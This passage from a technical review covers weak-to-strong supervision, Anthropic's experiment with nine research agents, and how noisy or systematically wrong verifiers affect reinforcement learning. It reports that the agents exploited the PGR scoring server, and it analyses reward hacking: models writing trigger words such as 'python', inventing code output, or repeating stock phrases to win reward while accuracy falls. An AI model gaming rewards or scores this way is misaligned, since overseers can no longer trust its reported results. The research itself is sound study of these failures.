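A developer can try to make the supervisor better instead of filtering its labels. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, and the supervisor reads both sides before deciding. This could help if a person or a weak model can recognise a flaw that a debater points out, even one they would never have found themselves. But a persuasive argument for the wrong answer could mislead them. Lang, Huang and Li reported in 2025 that debate helps weak-to-strong training.

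A related method, critic training, rewards the strong model for writing critiques that help the supervisor judge. It was also one of the four methods that Wen and colleagues tuned, none of which recovered more than 23% of the gap. This is weak evidence about human supervisors, because the supervisor in that study was a model with only half a billion parameters and may have been unable to follow a good critique.

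Adding more supervisors is simpler, but has mixed results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept only the multiple-choice labels on which two weak models agreed. Compared with random weak labels, this raised the score of OLMo2-13B from 74.7% to 76.7%, but lowered the scores of the three largest Qwen students by about a point each. Trust functions did better for all eight students. The two weak models agree more often on easy questions, and filtering by agreement keeps any mistakes they share, which may explain the lower scores.

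### A more accurate supervisor can produce a worse student

Li and Cai prove that a developer with several supervisors can be wrong to give the most weight to the most accurate one. In their linear setting, as in the theory of Charikar and colleagues, the student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent.

Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 5, of which the student inherits 1, and another has a squared error of 3, all of which the student inherits. If the student can represent the truth, its error is 1 under the first supervisor and 3 under the second, so the less accurate supervisor produces the better student.

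For a mix of supervisors with weights $w$ that add up to one, the student's error is

$$E_0 + w^\top \Gamma w,$$

where $E_0$ is the error of a student trained on correct labels, and the matrix $\Gamma$ records the size of each inherited error and how far they coincide. Weights chosen to make the supervisors' combined answers as accurate as possible ignore how much of each error the student inherits. They may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

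No amount of unlabelled data can reveal the best mix of supervisors. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical, and only the correct answers differ. The best mix gives the first supervisor five eighths of the weight in one situation and three eighths in the other.

A fairly small number of correct labels can close the remaining gap. To weight $m$ supervisors, a developer has to estimate at most $m-1$ numbers, however complex the student is. With $n$ correct labels, the expected error exceeds that of the best mix by at most $v^2(m-1)/n$, where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the mean square of the labels. For five supervisors and $v^2 = 1$, 400 correct labels keep the excess to at most 0.01.

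These results assume squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels. These assumptions cover a linear probe but not the fine-tuning of a whole network. All the experiments used synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open how often, in practice, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to the student. In an example they built with structured errors, the rank correlation between the two was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no structure.

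### Nine agents look for a better method

In April 2026, Anthropic published the experiment behind the reported PGR of 0.97. Wen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this kind of research. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to say which of two chatbot replies was better. The test included comparisons from the same sources as the training data and from two other benchmarks.

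Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation and critic training. Their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own isolated computing environment. The agents shared their findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

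Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. When nine agents started without these suggestions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the human figure, according to Anthropic. Prescribing a fixed workflow also made the agents less effective, because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before a full training run.

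The comparison with the two researchers is not entirely fair, because they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. But some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the most confident half of the weak labels, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and scored 0.68. Since the researchers had also tried training on confident labels, tuning probably accounts for part of the difference.

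The agents also drew heavily on earlier ideas. One of their methods, overlap density, has the same name as a method Shin and colleagues published in 2024, although Wen and colleagues describe it as alien. The agents' version uses different signals, including whether an example's nearest neighbours have the same weak label. It keeps the best-scoring half of the examples and achieved a PGR of 0.75.

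### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

Another of the agents' methods, which they called EM posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, the procedure behind the Dawid–Skene model. The agents' version lets the error rates vary from case to case, and uses the strong model as a second source of evidence:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which reply is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders. With three prompts this gives six measurements of how strongly it favours A over B.
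2. For each pair of replies, record the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Use these features to estimate two probabilities for each pair: that the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and that it chooses A when B is better. The method picks the estimates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
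4. Combine the weak label with the strong model's preference by Bayes's rule, to get a probability that A is better.
5. Adjust how extreme these probabilities are, then train the student on them.
6. Repeat the estimates with the trained student's predictions in place of the original model's. The method does this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives A a 30% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses A. For pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses A 80% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is. The odds in favour of A are

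$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.86,$$

which is a probability of about 46%. The student therefore trains on a nearly neutral label, even though its supervisor chose A. If the supervisor had chosen A equally often in both cases, its label would carry no information, and the result would stay at the strong model's 30%.

This method trains the student without correct labels, but the agents used PGR scores, which come from correct labels, to decide which ideas to pursue.

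### Does the result hold elsewhere?

The agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked, so the test set was effectively a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If someone scores 100 equally good methods on the same test, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high through luck alone. The agents also found ways to exploit the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this.

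Datasets that the agents had not used provide a better test. The researchers applied the two best methods to judging computer programs and solutions to mathematics problems. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was about twice that of the best human-tuned method, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the original improvement. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much poorer for code.

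The most demanding test used Claude Sonnet 4, data about which chat replies people find helpful, and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 is not among the five that Wen and colleagues explain in detail, and neither account reports a production test of a method with that score. The failure is therefore evidence against one of the agents' better methods, and only indirectly against the 0.97 result.

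Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to step 1. The production model showed only weak preferences between the replies when it had to answer with a single letter, A or B. In the example above, a strong model with no preference would start at 50% instead of 30%, and the supervisor's choice of A would then raise the chance that A is better to 67%. The label still favours the supervisor's choice, so the student has little correction to learn from. The researchers suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew. They did not try letting it reason before answering, or measuring its preferences in a richer way. Alternatively, the model may have had little relevant knowledge to bring out, and a single failed attempt can't distinguish between these explanations.

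In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures. This extends automated research to other problems but does not retest the weak-to-strong result. No independent group appears to have replicated the 0.97 result. A convincing replication would fix the method in advance and score it once, on new data and with a much larger student model.

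## How much error can a reward contain before learning fails?

A wrong label trains a student to give a particular wrong answer, which it might never have given by itself. Reinforcement learning changes how often the student gives answers it already produces, so a mistaken reward makes a wrong answer more likely or a right one less likely.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It repeats four steps:

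1. Sample a group of answers to one question.
2. Score each answer with the verifier, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.
3. Normalise the scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Update the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

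Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. If it accepts seven out of eight, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65. Each answer with the rarer verdict always has an advantage further from zero, and when all eight verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero. Practical versions also use clipping, which limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, and some add a penalty for diverging from the original model.

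### The verifier has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones

*Rate or Fate?* works out how mistaken verdicts affect this process. The verifier accepts a share TPR of right answers (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of wrong ones (the false-positive rate). The result depends on the difference,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$ and a coin toss has $J = 0$. If both kinds of error have the same rate $r$, then $J = 1-2r$, which is also the factor by which random errors weaken labels.

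Let $p$ be the chance that the model answers a given question wrongly. The average reward is TPR for a right answer and FPR for a wrong one. Normalising subtracts the same mean from both and divides both by the same standard deviation $\sigma$, so in a large group the average advantage of a right answer is higher than that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. The verifier accepts a share $q = \text{TPR}(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p$ of all answers, so $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

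Training acts on the log-odds of a wrong answer, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A sampled wrong answer with advantage $A$ moves $z$ in proportion to $A(1-p)$, and a right one moves it in proportion to $-Ap$. Since wrong answers come up with probability $p$ and right ones with probability $1-p$, the average movement is proportional to $-p(1-p)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

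$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only $J$ can change sign. If it is positive, errors become rarer, and if it is negative, they become more common.

A verifier that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. When half of the model's answers are wrong, the verifier accepts 55% of all answers, and $\sigma$ is almost exactly 0.5, the same as with a perfect verifier. The model therefore learns about half as fast as it would with perfect verdicts. When 90% of its answers are wrong, it learns only about a third as fast. A perfect verifier would then accept only 10% of all answers, so each acceptance would count heavily, whereas this verifier accepts 35%, and most of those are wrong.

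The slowdown can be much worse near the end of training. According to the equation, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only to $1/t$ if it sometimes does. Late in training, cutting the error to a hundredth therefore requires increasing the total training time about tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The paper's rule of thumb that $J = 0.5$ doubles the training needed holds only while the model is getting about half its answers right.

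To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversed the unit tests' pass/fail results at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
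| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. The paper's title refers to a stronger prediction, that noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate, so every run with a positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy. The experiment ended too early to show this, while the noisier runs were still behind.

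The two rows with $J = 0.3$ suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. The equation explains this for a model that starts out mostly wrong. At 12.8% accuracy, $\sigma$ is 0.19 if the verifier makes only false rejections and 0.44 if only false acceptances, so learning is initially about 2.3 times as fast with false rejections. Late in training, learning should be faster with false acceptances.

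The last row is harder to explain because it shows a collapse at $J = -0.1$, where the equation predicts a slow decline. The researchers suspect that their software made the reward worse by giving zero to answers that exceeded the length limit.

The theory's most important assumption is that every wrong answer to a question is equally likely to be accepted. If the verifier always accepts one recognisable kind of wrong answer, that kind receives more reward on average than a right answer, and training favours it even though $J$ is positive overall. The derivation also assumes small updates, large groups and a model that sometimes gets the question right.

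It also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model. With that penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the original model. Noise reduces $J$, which weakens the reward's pull and so lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a reward based on how many of three unit tests each program passed. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for its whole group of answers with a set probability, so a problem with reversed results on one pass could receive correct ones on the next.

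In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys that stayed the same throughout training. They also trained five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, to turn questions into database queries. They took 600 examples from a public dataset, found errors in 372 of them, and compared the original reference queries with hand-corrected versions.

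| Experiment | Type of error | Share affected | Result compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, code | Whole group reversed, redrawn each time | 20% | Less than 1 point lower |
| | | 30% | About 2 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Fixed wrong answer key | 10% | 1.5% lower |
| | | 100% | 8% to 10% lower |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Human errors in reference queries | 62% | 5.7% to 12.1% lower |

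The two papers' results hardly conflict at low noise. Plesner and colleagues' 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points below clean training to 1.8 above it, so it is compatible with a loss like the one Zhu and Kang measured at 10%. Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold. Their model's performance also dropped substantially at 40% noise.

The main difference is the kind of noise. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, or 60% of it at $p = 0.2$, so every problem still pushes the model in the right direction on average. But a wrong answer key always rejects right answers and accepts only the wrong answer that matches it, so $J$ is never positive for that problem. If 20% of the keys are wrong, the model receives perfect verdicts on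 80% of the problems and misleading ones on the rest, however long it trains.

Reversing whole groups also appears to be the least harmful of the four kinds of noise that Plesner and colleagues tried. At a rate of 10%, their model's final score was 0.883, compared with 0.884 with clean verdicts. The score was 0.863 when they reversed the results for individual answers and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results, though these last two figures come from only two runs each.

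Data cleaning explains why Zhu and Kang's results differ from those of a widely discussed 2025 study by Shao and colleagues. In that study, training on wrong answers came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answer keys from the study, but when they inspected 20 of the answers, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 models and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data, after which training on wrong answers came out 9% below clean training. This does not affect the comparison with Plesner and colleagues, because they ran the programs and then reversed the results themselves.

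As a baseline, Zhu and Kang also rewarded the model just for putting its final answer in a box, whatever the answer was. This worked at least as well as training on wrong answer keys, so the model had probably learned little from the wrong keys beyond the format.

Much of the improvement in Plesner and colleagues' model may also have come from formatting. Its score rose from 0.487 to nearly 0.9, but before training many of its answers did not finish within the length limit. Part of the reward, a penalty for answers without a proper code block, stayed accurate at every noise level.

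Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's marks kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect results than the larger one. Each score comes from a single run, and each judge marked a different model's answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one kind of error.

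### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, the reward can be corrected much as Natarajan and colleagues corrected the loss for noisy labels. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde R$ with

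$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

For the verifier that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, an accepted answer scores 1.4 and a rejected one −0.6. A right answer then averages $0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1$, and a wrong one averages $0.3 \times 1.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0$, the same as with perfect verdicts.

In GRPO, however, this correction would have no effect before normalisation, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore skip normalisation and use the corrected rewards directly.

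Their forward correction needs only the rate of false rejections, $\rho_1$. It weights accepted answers by $\rho_1$ and rejected ones by $\rho_1 - 1$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then zero for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. Lowering the probability of wrong answers raises that of right ones, so the average update points in the same direction as one based on perfect verdicts.

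Cai and colleagues estimated $\rho_1$ during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. On six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 25.2% before training, 41.1% after ordinary training with the rule-based verifier, and 43.1% with the forward correction. Training with a language model as the only judge gave 29.6%.

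They also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Ordinary training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The simple theory does not predict the drop under ordinary training, since $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format.

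Zhu and Kang got much less from the forward correction, even when they supplied the true error rate. When half of the answer keys were wrong, neither it nor four other modified algorithms consistently improved on ordinary GRPO. When the errors were human mistakes in database queries, models trained with the correction performed 5.1% to 16.3% worse than models trained on clean data. As with noisy labels, correcting for an average error rate can't fix a question whose key is always wrong.

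It is also unclear how much of Cai and colleagues' improvement came from knowing the error rate. With $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the forward correction weights a rejection four times as heavily as an acceptance, which changes training even if every verdict is right. Varying the assumed rate between 0.1 and 0.3 made little difference. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but it is also consistent with the improvement coming mostly from the change in weighting.

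### Why did random rewards help some models?

If $J = 0$, training should not improve a model. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

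Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits each update. A random reward favours no particular answer, but they argue that clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style resembling computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi describe research that found the bias from clipping too small to act as a training signal. That research also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, and attributes them to the strength of the starting model.

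Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore studies how training with meaningless rewards might switch a model from reasoning to recall.

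The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found that the model did much worse when its questions came in the official chat format. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting used to the test's format. The same training barely helped a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions.

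More recent experiments support a role for the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used coin tosses to reward OLMo-2 for its responses to random strings of tokens. In one version, the random text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Results with and without the instruction differed sharply, as they also did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The reward contained no information about correctness, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour the model already had, and some of the random updates then reinforced it.

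These explanations are compatible, but the studies' prompts, models and settings differ too much to show how much each explanation contributes. The effect does not appear in every Qwen model or task. In the *Rate or Fate?* experiment, coin-toss verdicts improved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.6 points on Python problems. A large gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5-Math model is therefore weak evidence that a noisy reward taught it anything.

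Random rewards also differ from random answer keys. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the correct answers, the model's scores fell 6.7% to 27.8% below where they started.

### Learning from eight examples

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested scarce, noisy and self-generated rewards on the same Qwen and Llama models, which they trained on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. Selecting problems this way required knowing the correct answers.

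In the first experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained the models on only eight problems, with correct rewards. They tracked the average training reward and recorded when it first reached 99% of its highest value, a point they call saturation. The table shows how many points three models trained on mathematics had gained by saturation on MATH-500 and on SCP-Hard, a set of difficult science problems.

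| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 | SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +3.9 |

At the step where each of these runs saturated, the same model trained on 2,048 problems was no better on the mathematics tests, but this comparison covers only early training. Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalise well, while the number of problems made little difference to the Qwen models on mathematics and science.

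Llama saturated quickly because it was memorising the eight answers. Once a model gets every training problem right, it has nothing more to learn from them. The Qwen models took longer, and their scores on new problems rose along with their training reward. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining rather than to anything inherent in the two families. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen also saturated faster.

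Some of the gains on MATH-500 call for the same caution as those from random rewards. Training on eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.0 points, almost exactly the gain Shao and colleagues got from random rewards with the same model. Much of this gain could come from better formatting or recall.

To make the rewards noisy, Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Up to 30% wrong answers had little effect in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong answers, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did noticeably worse at 50% and above. This conflicts less with Zhu and Kang than it seems to, because a model can improve on its starting point and still fall well short of what clean training would achieve. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost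 equally fast at every noise level, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

Llama failed even though its answers were more varied than Qwen's, which Rahman and colleagues found by having a language model group the answers by meaning. They then had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each answer supported its conclusion, a property they call faithfulness. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers were faithful much less often than Qwen's. On science problems, nearly all models scored high on faithfulness, and the variety of the faithful answers better predicted which model would generalise.

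### When a model grades its own answers

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, trains a model without an answer key. It samples many answers to a question from the model, treats the most common one as correct and rewards every answer that matches it.

Rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer works as well as a perfect verifier when that answer is right, but when it is wrong, training rewards that wrong answer and never a right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, and these figures are reversed for a second question. With enough samples, training pushes its accuracy towards 100% on the first question and 0% on the second. Average accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, which is what a majority vote would have scored without any training. The model can do better only if what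 it learns on some questions helps it with others.

The size of the majority is a partial guide to whether its answer is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-3B answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times. Answers that came up very often were mostly right, and rare ones were mostly wrong. Answers of intermediate frequency could be right or wrong, and the paper identifies them as a major source of false rewards.

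With longer training, a majority-vote reward can stop depending on the question, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Once all the answers in a group agree, every advantage is zero, so the majority-vote reward can't reverse the collapse. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains from majority voting, on both mathematics and science. The researchers also rewarded models for confidence in their own text, and performance eventually collapsed in every setting.

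### Preparing a model to learn from weak rewards

Rahman and colleagues then tried to repair the Llama model before reinforcement learning. They gave some copies of the base Llama-3.2-3B further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned the models on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on each version with eight examples, with 70% wrong answers and with majority-vote rewards.

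The version with both the extra pretraining and the reasoning traces did best in all three settings. Reasoning traces alone brought modest gains with eight examples and with majority voting, but none with 70% wrong answers. Fine-tuning on final solutions failed except with noisy rewards, where it brought modest gains, but only after the extra pretraining.

The traces also made the model's reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation, as Rahman and colleagues had predicted. This does not prove that faithfulness caused the improvement, because the traces also contained almost four times as much text as the final solutions and showed the model how to work through problems at length. The researchers had also kept only traces that ended in the correct answer, so the model was trained on tens of thousands of reliable examples before it could learn from eight.

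## What happens when the errors are systematic?

A student trained on labels can copy its supervisor's systematic errors but not exploit them, while a student trained by reinforcement learning can do both. If a verifier regularly accepts some kind of wrong answer, the student is rewarded each time it gives one. The student can't exploit random errors this way, because they are equally likely for every kind of wrong answer.

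### When a rare wrong answer earns the most

Suppose that, on a certain type of question, 40% of a student's answers are correct, 59% are wrong in ordinary ways and 1% are wrong in one unusual way. The verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of the unusual ones. These figures are invented, and the results that follow are calculated from them.

A developer who tested this verifier before training would probably be satisfied. It gives the right verdict 85% of the time, and 82% of the answers it accepts are correct. It accepts only 11% of all wrong answers, so $J$, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is about 0.69. If the errors were random, a $J$ of this size would be more than enough for learning.

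A correct answer earns an average reward of 0.80, but an unusual wrong answer earns 0.95, so a student that maximises its reward will give that wrong answer every time.

It does not go there directly. In a simple model of training, each kind of answer grows or shrinks according to its average reward $r_i$. After an amount of training $t$, its share is

$$s_i(t) \propto s_i(0)\,e^{t\,r_i}.$$

| $t$ | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Unusual wrong | Average reward | Right verdicts |
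|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 59% | 1% | 0.39 | 85% |
| 7 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.80 | 75% |
| 20 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 0.85 | 55% |
| 40 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 0.94 | 12% |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary wrong answers with correct ones, because the difference in reward between them is large. The share of correct answers peaks at about 92% and then falls, while the average reward keeps rising. The verifier's rules stay the same, but its accuracy drops from 85% to 12% because the student now gives mostly the kind of answer the verifier misjudges. The share of correct answers peaks exactly when $J$ reaches zero.

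Starting with fewer of the unusual answers only delays the outcome. They overtake correct answers when $t$ is about 25 if their initial share is 1%, and when $t$ is about 86 if it is one in a million. But in practice, training uses a limited number of samples and can't reinforce an answer that never appears in them.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, the formula above with $t = 1/\lambda$ gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this known form in their experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

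Each row after the first therefore also shows where training would settle under a particular penalty weight. A weight of 1/7 leaves the student 92% correct, and a weight of 1/20 leaves it 67% correct. A weight of 1 holds the student so close to its starting point that it reaches only 57%. The penalty can stop training near the peak, but it does not change which answer receives the most reward. Finding the right weight also requires a reliable measure of correctness.

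### What the verifier's own records cannot show

Moya and colleagues give a general condition for this pattern, assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Let $p$ be the share of answers the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The student is then correct $p(1-q)$ of the time. Its accuracy falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt},$$

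which means that wrong answers are displacing correct ones faster than total acceptance is growing. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%, the student's accuracy falls from 45% to 42%. The developer sees only that the reward has gone up by ten points.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record can reliably detect this. Two tasks can have the same questions and the same verifier, but in one every answer the verifier accepts is correct, while in the other some are wrong. The student receives the same rewards in both, so the training records are the same and any alarm based on them goes off equally often. For the same reason, no adjustment that uses only the verifier and the student, including a penalty for moving away from the original model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

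That is a worst-case result, and a developer who knows something else about the task can often rule out one of the two possibilities. Moya and colleagues get that knowledge from audits, reliable checks of some of the accepted answers. In their language-model experiment, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the trend.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

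In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave verifiers systematic errors. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. These sums can be checked exactly, so the researchers could track the models' true accuracy throughout training.

Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did systematically rejecting correct answers in a particular format. In the second case, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. Systematically accepting wrong answers did more damage. One verifier accepted any answer that was close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the models had little to learn from and their accuracy levelled off below that of clean training.

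Other verifiers accepted any output that contained a particular word, and the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but with "python" the model began to write computer code and make up the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In the three-answer example, training would likewise favour correct answers over an unusual answer that the verifier accepted half the time.

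The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Training could collapse even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. One lopsided pattern of errors caused a collapse, while a symmetric pattern with all of those errors and more caused only a plateau.

These errors were artificial, but similar failures occur with ordinary verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model judged the answers and tended to accept certain stock phrases. After training, one of these phrases made up 94% of the student's outputs. They also report that the share of wrong answers one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger, although that measurement did not involve reinforcement learning.

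Some systematic errors do not lead to a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines naturally occurring gaps in tests for short programs, which let some wrong code pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps raised the training reward but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and that the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. Such an error is most harmful when the student can reproduce it across many questions. A stronger student may be able to do this when a weaker one can't, so a verifier that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

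### Optimising a learned reward too far

A reward model trained on human preferences has too many errors to list separately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the combined effect of such errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

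They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. The other method was reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

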